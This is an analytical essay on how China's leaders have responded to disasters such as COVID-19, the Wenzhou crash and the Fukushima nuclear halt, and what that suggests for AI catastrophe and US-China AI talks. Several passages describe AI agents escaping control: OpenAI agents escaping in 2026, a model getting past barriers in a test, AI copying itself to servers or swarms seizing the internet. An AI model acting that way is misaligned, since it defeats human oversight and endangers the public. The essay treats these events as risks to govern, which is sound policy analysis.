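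Beijing moved much faster after a technical failure. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding their passengers. Within weeks, three agencies summoned officials from the cities with self-driving pilot programmes, and regulators suspended new licences across the industry. Regulators resumed issuing them only after a safety review that ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither Baidu nor the government has publicly explained what went wrong.

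The second freeze is better evidence than the first of how Beijing would respond to an AI catastrophe, because the worry was mainly that an AI system had failed, not that it worked too well. It suggests that a visible accident can make Beijing stop a favoured industry for about three months. But regulators had a simple way to do this, because companies need a licence to add robotaxis. Training a frontier model requires no such licence, and an escaped model, unlike a stalled car, would not stay in one place.

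## How has the Party handled other dangerous technologies and disasters?

China's leaders have usually taken drastic precautions only after something had visibly gone wrong, in China or abroad, but they have then accepted large sacrifices. Three months without new robotaxis is minor compared with the 19 months in which Beijing approved no nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, or with nearly three years of zero-COVID. The worst failures came before the leadership acted, while lower-level officials still had reasons to keep quiet.

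### The argument that China is the likeliest place for an AI disaster

In May 2023 two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used China's past to predict how it would handle AI. Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, argue roughly as follows:

1. China's leaders want to lead the world in AI by 2030, and rushed national projects have ended badly before. The worst was Mao's Great Leap Forward, when about 30 million people starved.
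2. Chinese companies and officials tolerate more technological risk than Americans do, partly because censors hide past accidents. The public can't demand reforms after a disaster it has never heard of.
3. When something does go wrong, officials conceal it to protect their careers, and a small problem grows into a large one.
4. AI accidents are therefore more dangerous in China than anywhere else.

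This argument is about accidents, such as a cyberweapon that spreads far beyond its target, so it applies even without superintelligence. It also applies even if China's leaders care about safety. Soviet leaders had good reason to want Chernobyl to run safely, but a reactor there still exploded under the system they ran.

Drexel repeated the argument in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), written with Caleb Withers, which calls the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated part of the problem. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel judged that, despite Beijing's regulations, China's poor safety culture was probably more dangerous than any gap in diplomacy, and urged the United States to extend its lead. That advice is in tension with the 2023 article, which says that countries trying to catch up take more risks than countries in front.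 By June 2026, in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel was writing mainly about whose values AI would spread.

The main weakness of the 2023 article is that nearly all its examples are failures. A list of American disasters would be frightening too. A fairer test would include a case where Beijing was careful, as well as what officials did after each failure.

### Three and a half weeks in Wuhan

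On 29 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported seven cases of an unusual pneumonia. Three of the patients came from one family that had not been to the seafood market where most of the other early patients worked or shopped. This strongly suggested that the disease could spread between people.

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, which officials had covered up for months, the Chinese government built a network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago who wrote a history of the Covid-19 outbreak, said in Peaple's interview *Dali Yang* (2024) that nobody used the network for the first cases. The head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found out about the outbreak from social media on 30 December 2019.

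Local officials then made the outbreak harder to detect. They counted only patients with a link to the market, which left out people who had caught the virus from each other. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat group. National television reported that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering", which frightened staff at the city's hospitals, according to the Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020).

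From 5 to 17 January the national CDC registered no cases from local officials, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* notes that Wuhan and its province, Hubei, held their annual political meetings from 6 to 17 January. The overlap is suspicious, but the Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

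China's leaders knew enough about the coronavirus outbreak to worry before they warned the public. Xi later said he had given instructions about it on 7 January. According to a memo quoted in The Standard's *China memo pointed to virus spreading between people*, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government did not warn the public until 20 January, by which time more than 3,000 people had caught the virus and Wuhan had held a banquet for tens of thousands. Some experts told Associated Press that the government may have been trying to prevent panic, and that it did act quickly in private during the six days before the warning.

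The Party later replaced its top officials in Wuhan and Hubei, and by 21 February 2020 the authorities had punished 620 officials in Wuhan, according to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China in Fighting COVID-19*. Many may have deserved it, but blaming Wuhan also drew attention away from the six days for which Beijing was responsible.

China did better with COVID-19 than with SARS in 2003, although it was unclear until the second epidemic how much the government had learned from the first. Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) points out that the government took more than two months to report SARS to the World Health Organization, and that it was quicker and more open about COVID-19.

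### From hiding the virus to fighting it at any price

On 23 January 2020 Beijing sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. China's economy shrank by 6.8 percent in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. For almost three years officials responded to even small outbreaks with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. By early December 2022 China had officially recorded only about 5,200 deaths from COVID. The true figure was probably higher, but the policy clearly saved many lives before vaccines arrived.

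The zero-Covid policy is the best evidence that China's leaders will accept enormous losses to fight a danger they believe in, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so sensibly. Officials kept spending heavily on tests and quarantine in 2022, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. They then dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, in the middle of winter. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Xiao and colleagues estimated in JAMA Network Open in 2023 that there were nearly 1.9 million excess deaths over two months.

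So the Party was slow to act and then took too long to stop. The delay in stopping matters for AI too, because a government that has staked its reputation on a policy may not want to hear that the policy no longer works.

### Why a wish for stability can make a disaster worse

Yang explains the silence in Wuhan mainly by incentives. The city had just hosted the World Military Games and wanted to boost its economy. Hospitals didn't want anyone to know that their doctors were infected. January is also when officials want the news to be full of their achievements. Everyone understood what was expected, so nobody had to order a cover-up.

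An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong even if nobody is especially wicked. Suppose that reporting a possible outbreak does a mayor 10 units of harm, through lost business and annoyed superiors, whether or not the outbreak turns out to be serious. If the mayor hides it and it spreads, the mayor's career is over, which counts as 100 units. The mayor is then better off hiding any outbreak with less than a 10 percent chance of spreading. For the country, a false alarm also does 10 units of harm, but an epidemic does 10,000, so the country is better off if the mayor reports any outbreak with more than a 0.1 percent chance of spreading. The mayor will therefore hide outbreaks with a chance of spreading between 0.1 and 10 percent, even though the country would benefit from hearing about them.

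Beijing can try to fix this by punishing concealment more harshly, but a mayor can lose only one career, however bad the disaster gets. Punishment also gives an official who has already hidden something a reason to keep hiding it. The better solution is to make honest reporting safer by protecting people who raise false alarms. Leaders who care a great deal about stability tend to punish them instead, because a false alarm is itself a disturbance, and so a sincere wish to avoid disasters can cause one.

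Officials can also benefit directly from silence. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people caught HIV from selling blood or receiving contaminated blood, while local officials suppressed the evidence for years. Drexel and Kelley report that many of those officials were promoted even after the facts were known.

Xi has made some of this worse. Yang says that officials have become more afraid of taking risks and that Party rules now require them to refer major cases to their superiors. Xi has complained that authorities at every level wait for his instructions, which is a likely result of these changes.

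Some of the delay in Wuhan, however, came from honest mistakes rather than concealment. Some experts believed the virus came from animals and would not spread far, because SARS had come from animals and most early patients had a link to the market. They also worried that a broader case definition would mean testing too many people in flu season. Experts at an AI company could make the same sort of mistake by testing only for the dangers they already expected.

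### The Wenzhou train crash

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then failed to show that the track was occupied.

Leaders already had reason to doubt the railway ministry. In February, during a corruption investigation, they had removed the minister, Liu Zhijun, who had pushed the network's breakneck expansion. Three weeks before the crash, his successor cut the top speed of the fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour as a precaution, but this did not address the signals.

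Workers buried part of the wreckage within a day, and propaganda officials told newspapers not to look into the causes. Chinese social media users were furious, and censors could not keep up. Within a week Premier Wen Jiabao had visited the site and promised an open investigation. In August the State Council suspended approvals of new railway lines and ordered safety checks. Its report that December blamed design flaws in the signalling equipment and careless vetting by the railway ministry, and named 54 officials for punishment. In 2013 Beijing abolished the ministry and separated the running of trains from their regulation.

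Drexel and Kelley count Wenzhou among the scandals after which officials found scapegoats and promised reforms that had limited effect on public safety. They are right about the concealment, but their verdict on the reforms seems too harsh, since the high-speed network grew several-fold in the next decade without a comparable collision. They are more convincing in arguing that a similar accident would now attract less scrutiny because Xi has tightened control of the media. Public anger online did much to drive the investigation, and today's censors might well silence such anger within hours.

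### Fukushima and the nuclear halt

Nuclear power is the best counterexample to their argument, though they don't mention it. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Five days later the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants in China and ordered inspections of every existing one. At the time China had 13 reactors running and about twice as many under construction, the largest building programme in the world.

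Approvals did not resume until October 2012, with stricter safety standards and only for coastal sites. Several inland provinces had been preparing sites, but more than a decade later none had an operating plant. In a summary of the inspections, officials judged China's plants broadly safe but admitted some shortcomings, including in flood protection.

No Chinese reactor had failed, so this was a precaution. Leaders may also have wanted to calm the public, since shoppers that week were emptying shelves of iodised salt, wrongly believing it would protect them from radiation. Either way, Beijing showed it can learn from another country's accident and slow an industry it badly wants.

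China gave up less by halting than it might seem, though. Companies kept building most of the reactors they had already started, and coal plants could supply the missing electricity. No rival was going to gain a decisive advantage over China by building reactors during those 19 months, and several countries were also becoming more cautious about nuclear power.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. The experiment probably failed to give the girls the intended resistance, and it may have harmed them in ways that nobody can yet measure.

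Chinese guidelines had forbidden this kind of experiment since 2003, but they carried no serious penalties. State media at first praised He, then deleted the praise as scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the work. Within days, the government ordered him to stop. Investigators in Guangdong province said he had forged ethics documents and avoided supervision. There is no public evidence that national leaders knew about the experiment beforehand. In December 2019, after a closed trial, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Implanting edited embryos became a crime in March 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

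Drexel and Kelley take the early praise as a sign of China's real attitude and say that new laws contain loopholes. They may mean privately funded research, which is hard to supervise, but a prison sentence of up to seven years is a serious deterrent.

Officials foresaw the danger 15 years in advance but addressed it in unenforceable guidance, and they made the rule enforceable only after someone had broken it. AI policy is uncomfortably similar, since the AI Safety Governance Framework describes the risk of AI seizing power but is also unenforceable.

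### Before or after harm at home?

| Case | Where the harm came first | When leaders took strong action | What officials hid | What the response cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear halt, 2011 | Japan | Within 5 days | Little, as far as is known | 19 months without approvals, and no inland plants |
| Wenzhou crash, 2011 | China | Within 3 weeks | Wreckage, and reporting on the causes | Slower trains and delayed lines |
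| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | China | Within days of the news, but no specific criminal law for over two years | Most details of the investigation and trial | Little, outside one field of research |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | China | After about three and a half weeks | Doctors' warnings and signs of spread between people | Years of lockdowns |

The nuclear halt was the only one of the four cases in which leaders acted before harm occurred in China, and it followed a disaster abroad. Leaders did not accept a large loss in any of the four because of a forecast alone. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and successful precautions attract less attention than disasters, so outsiders may have missed some.

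Officials also hid the most when the problem began under their own authority, whereas nobody in China had to admit a mistake over Fukushima. This suggests that Beijing would respond better to an AI accident in California than to one in Hangzhou.

### Do democracies do better?

The Fukushima nuclear accident happened in Japan, a democracy. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, which ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike it, but the company did not build defences in time. After the accident, Tepco's president told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

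Americans have their own examples. Boeing misled regulators about flight-control software on its 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. Beijing had less to lose because the plane was American and the two countries were in a trade war, though Chinese airlines had nearly a hundred of the planes. The Associated Press acknowledged that governments around the world also wasted weeks or even months during the pandemic.

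Democracies are better at finding out what went wrong after a disaster. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission that called Fukushima a man-made disaster, and American prosecutors and congressional investigators exposed what Boeing had done. Beijing sent inspectors to investigate how police had treated Li Wenliang, who died of COVID and became a public hero, but it has never allowed an independent inquiry into the government's handling of the first weeks of the outbreak. This difference supports the second step of Drexel and Kelley's argument, about learning from mistakes, more than their claim that authoritarian states are much more likely to make them.

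### What carries over to AI

Almost the same career incentives apply to AI. An engineer who notices a model behaving strangely would have to tell a manager who is racing to release it, in a city that depends on the company for growth. Local officials who were willing to disable air monitors to protect steelworks might be reluctant to pass on the warning. There would also be fewer witnesses than in Wuhan, where doctors at several hospitals saw the same symptoms and documents leaked within minutes. Only a few people in one building might know of an early sign of danger in an AI model.

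Dangers in an AI model can be harder to hide than a virus outbreak. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so foreign researchers can look for dangers that the company or its local government would rather not discuss. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past its barriers during a British government test in August 2026, so Chinese officials had no chance to hide it. But such tests can't catch a model that escapes before its release.

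Beijing's power to stop things carries over too, although training an AI model, unlike building a reactor, needs no licence that it could withhold.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a small test of whether China would respond to a foreign AI accident as it did to Fukushima. Within weeks, a CAC official cited such escapes as a warning, but more than four months later Beijing had not suspended the training of any class of AI model. The comparison is a little unfair, since Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and the escaped agents caused no comparable harm. Still, it suggests that a foreign AI accident would have to be much worse for Beijing to suspend training, or that competition with the United States makes Beijing less willing to do so.

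China recovered from all four disasters, which is the hardest difference to account for when comparing them with an AI catastrophe. Zero-COVID is good evidence of how Beijing would respond to an AI disaster it could eventually control. If an AI shut down hospitals and power stations, Beijing would probably react fiercely, perhaps after weeks of damaging denial.

If people lost control of AI for good, a fierce reaction would come too late. Twenty-five days passed between Zhang Jixian's report and the lockdown of Wuhan, but an AI system that could copy itself to other servers might escape control within hours. The threat of punishment would also be useless, because no one would have the power left to punish an official who hid the first signs. To prevent such a disaster, China's leaders would have to make a large sacrifice based on only a forecast or a smaller accident. Of these four cases,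 the nuclear halt is the closest they came to doing that.

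## Would Beijing accept limits on AI alongside the United States?

In September 2026 China's government had an unusually good opportunity to say whether it wanted AI to advance more slowly, but did not take it. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Within two days the foreign ministry and the state newspaper Global Times attacked the essay, mainly because it proposed holding China back. The Chinese and American governments have since agreed to discuss AI's dangers and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has offered to limit its own AI development.

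### A slowdown with conditions attached

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed a three-part plan. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, promising outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*.

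But Amodei wanted China to stay behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had made a similar case in May, arguing that democracies had a large lead in computing power, partly because of export controls, and should not squander it.

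The Global Times replied the next day with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU. de usar un "manual de Guerra Fría" contra su IA* (2026) lists the three measures that the newspaper objected to:

- a ban on selling powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China
- action against "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one
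- tighter security at AI companies to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned.

The newspaper also accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The accusation is hostile but not absurd, since his plan would have China negotiate from a weaker position. The newspaper's objection to tighter security is harder to understand if Beijing fears a catastrophe, because terrorists could also use stolen model weights. Perhaps the editors resented the suggestion that the thieves would be Chinese.

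On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He could have meant fear of AI or fear of China. In the remarks that news agencies carried, neither Guo nor the Global Times said whether AI companies everywhere should slow down on equal terms. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, treated the reply as a refusal to slow down, but Beijing could reject Amodei's terms and still want a slower pace. The Global Times editors argued for including China because shutting it out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

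President Trump's refusal was much clearer. That weekend he dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A few days earlier his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, had said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese leaders could say the same about the Americans, and there is no public sign that either government had asked the other to pause.

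A post by the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September may have set out Beijing's conditions for such a conversation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes two of them. The United States must distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition and show that any rules bind its own companies. The post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This comes closer to accepting limits than anything in the replies to Amodei, though a broadcaster's post doesn't commit the government.

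### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024). Xi made the pledge at the same meeting where he criticised American export controls. He probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want a machine to make that decision.

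Progress then stopped for a while. In October 2025, Xi suggested to Trump that their countries could work together on several subjects, including AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases (The Diplomat, *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'*, 2025). The two leaders did not agree to start a formal AI dialogue until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

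The two sides have described their main agreements as follows. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An official summary made the same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | The countries "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI, and agreed to set up a "communication channel for SI incidents" | The countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
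| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Xi told Trump that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* gives the White House's wording from Lima. For the Washington summit, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The two texts match closely, except that the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua continued to use "AI".

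Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had prepared the September agreement in New York a few days earlier. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent said afterwards he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and gave "uncontrollable agents" as an example. So loss of control was at least on the American list of subjects. But Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

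The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is the vaguest. The public knows about it mainly from Bessent, who described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi's words from Xinhua, but they are about AI in general. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that by late November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. They would first have to decide which military actions are "major".

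Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He gave no details. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear how much of that exchange took place in Shenzhen.

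The incident channel could be useful even if neither government believes AI could cause human extinction. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese power stations, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But in mid-November the governments were still setting it up. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Hotlines between the two countries also have a poor record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

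### Four explanations

China's leaders might be talking to the Americans because they fear the same disaster. They might also want status and influence over the world's AI rules, relief from chip controls, or time to catch up. Each explanation predicts somewhat different conduct:

| Explanation | What Beijing should do | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Raise loss of control, share information about accidents and accept limits on its own companies | Raised human control at both autumn summits and agreed to an incident channel, but offered no limits |
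| Status and influence | Seek equal standing with Washington and build organisations that it leads | Both |
| Relief from chip controls | Make safety talks depend on chips, and stall when Washington tightens controls | Complained about the controls, but kept talking when Washington tightened them |
| Time to catch up | Encourage the Americans to slow down | Attacked the best-known American proposal to slow down |

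Xi told Trump in September that the leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Xi was not just echoing Trump, who was talking about winning at the time. But Xi had already used much the same words in public speeches, and repeating them in Washington did not commit China to anything new.

China's desire for status explains more of its actions. At the Shanghai conference in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators then claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. Xi also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives China a leading role in writing rules. Status explains the incident channel less well, because a private line for reporting accidents brings little prestige,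 although even a hotline gives China the role the Soviet Union once had opposite the United States.

American chips may not be Beijing's main aim in the AI talks. Scholars at Fudan University had good reason to predict that the dialogue would lean towards export controls, since the two countries' trade negotiators run it. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Xi still went ahead with the meeting and his remarks on human control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. If Beijing mainly wanted American chips, it would probably buy the ones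 on offer, unless it considers them too weak or too easy for Washington to cut off.

Trump seems to believe that China wants time. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said in September. How much time China needs is disputed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from a previous 12 to 14 months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more, and Trump puts it at a year or longer. Talks about testing and accidents don't slow anyone down, so a government that mainly wanted to gain time should be asking for something else.

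A government could have all four motives at once. A government with any one of them could easily accept everything China has agreed to so far, so the agreements can't show which motive matters most.

### Can they cooperate on safety without sharing chips?

Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would see an obvious problem with American proposals. If Washington wants China's help with the safety of frontier models while restricting the computing power needed to build them, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

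Some forms of cooperation on AI hardly depend on chips. Two rivals can warn each other about escaped AI agents, agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and publish research on controlling AI, even if they object to each other's export rules. Limits on training frontier models are much harder to separate from chips, because the two countries would start from different positions.

Suppose American companies can use 10 units of computing power to train a model next year, and Chinese companies can use 4. A treaty that capped both at 6 would restrict only the Americans, so Beijing could sign it without fearing AI at all. A cap of 3 would restrict both countries, so a Chinese proposal for one would be much better evidence of fear. A treaty that froze each country at its present level would make the American lead permanent, and Chinese leaders might refuse it even if they were terrified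 of losing control of AI. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but what we could infer from China's answer would still depend on the treaty's terms.

China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it would resist a freeze. Washington has long struggled to get Beijing into talks about nuclear arms. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed American ones, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A country that is behind and building up has little reason to accept a limit at current levels. AI differs in one important way, because a runaway American model could harm China no matter how many models China had of its own.

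Distrust of American AI companies would also make it hard to persuade Chinese researchers to support a freeze. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match or surpass Liu's own specialist programming within a year. Liu felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would advance anyway, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Even Chinese engineers who dislike the race might therefore oppose ending it while Anthropic is ahead.

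### Proposals from both countries

The Center for American Progress thinks the two governments can discuss the risk of losing control of AI even if they don't trust each other. Starting from the Party's wish to stay in power, it suggests that Chinese leaders probably worry less about their own AI companies, which they believe they can control, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing should be keen to learn how the Americans prevent accidents, even if it sees no need to restrain Chinese companies. This fits the CCTV post, which demanded that Washington investigate its own companies first.

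The think tank wanted the September talks to begin with an American technical briefing on the escape of OpenAI's agents. It then proposed five agreements, of which the governments have made one:

1. A "red phone" for urgent warnings about AI. They agreed to an incident channel in September.
2. A narrow definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI. They have not published one.
3. A working group on how each country uses testing and restrictions to control the pace of AI. The new dialogue may cover testing, but neither government has said that it will cover pace.
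4. A declaration that both countries will openly share research on keeping AI under control. Neither has announced one.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control. Each government published its own account of the summit instead.

The fourth proposal would be the easiest to carry out, because a country gains little by keeping safety methods secret. If American companies published theirs and Chinese companies used them, Americans would be safer too, even if China published nothing in return. The second proposal would be much harder, because each government could define the threat so that only the other's companies had to change.

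Chinese scholars have made similar suggestions. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls for better communication about major incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. She worries that governments will mistake a malfunction for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear pledge, and wants China and the United States to consider extending it to other strategic weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun also lists loss of control among the risks that neither country can handle alone.

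Xiao published her list in June, and the governments agreed to an incident channel three months later. Her ideas may have influenced officials, or she may have known what they were likely to accept. Her centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019, so both governments have had many chances to hear such proposals. Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes limiting how powerful a model may be.

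Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, also found Chinese experts and officials willing to discuss loss of control over AI. *Ahead of Beijing*, their account of the trip, concludes that there is a basis for structured dialogue. They went to argue for such dialogue, and they don't report what any official said, so their account is encouraging but hard to assess.

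### Would China keep a treaty once it made its own chips?

Even if Beijing signed a treaty limiting frontier AI, it might not comply. One argument is that China would keep to the treaty while it needed foreign chips and markets, because it could lose both by cheating. As Chinese companies learned to make advanced chips themselves, those losses would matter less. Meanwhile, the benefits of developing advanced AI first might look larger, and Beijing would eventually gain more by breaking the treaty than by keeping it.

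Suppose cheating on AI limits is worth 10 to China's leaders, and the United States and its allies would respond with an embargo. While China depends on foreign chips, it would lose 15 from the embargo, so it would comply. Once it makes its own chips, it would lose only 5, so it would cheat.

That calculation leaves out the leaders' fear of a catastrophe. If cheating would also restart a race with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and the leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, the race adds an expected loss of 10. The total expected loss from cheating is then 15, even with Chinese chips, and Beijing still does better to comply. So the argument is weaker for leaders who believed in the danger than for leaders who signed only to avoid punishment. If China still wanted limits after it no longer needed American chips, its interest in them would much more likely be sincere.

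The United States already has the same problem. American companies have the best chips and models, so China can't do much to punish Washington for breaking a treaty, and Washington has little reason to sign one that lets China catch up.

Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, which would leave time for a deal. But a threat to cut off chips can't persuade China to comply if Washington cuts them off anyway. To use chips to enforce a treaty, the United States would have to sell China more of them as long as China complied, and stop if it cheated. Washington is instead tightening its restrictions, and many Chinese commentators expect each new one to push their companies further towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls that now keep China behind will also shorten the time in which chips could help to enforce an agreement.

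A treaty could give China other reasons to stay in, such as a share of the profits from safe advanced AI or a senior role in a joint research project. The treaty would also need inspections to catch cheating. China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites, so it does not object to foreign inspectors on principle. But China chooses which sites are eligible for inspection, and an AI treaty that let each country choose which data centres to show would be nearly worthless.

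### Offers that would reveal a motive

The following offers would be costly signals, since leaders who only wanted prestige or chips would avoid them:

| Offer | What it would cost | Has either government made it publicly? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training that restricts its own companies | Slower progress at home | No |
| Foreign inspections of large data centres | Commercial and military secrets | No |
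| Tests of unreleased models by the other country's experts | Secrets about what the models can do | No, though both may compare testing methods |
| Prompt, detailed reports on its own AI accidents | Embarrassment, and clues to weaknesses | Only an agreement to set up a channel, with no published duty to report |

Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is more specific than anything either government has offered the other, but a company can't commit the United States. Before the September talks, Washington reportedly suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, which would require nothing of either government.

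Large offers seem unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, Washington might become less willing to talk as that lead shrinks, even though it would have less to lose from equal limits.

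Accident reports are the most realistic place to start, because both governments have already agreed to a channel for them. China could show it was serious by reporting an AI's escape from a Chinese company before foreigners found out. But Beijing would first have to learn of the escape, and the early weeks of COVID-19 give some reason to doubt that it would. China would also have to tell its main rival about a weakness in Chinese AI, at a time when Bessent was publicly calling Chinese models "dangerous". A government that cared mostly about its image would be very tempted to keep quiet.
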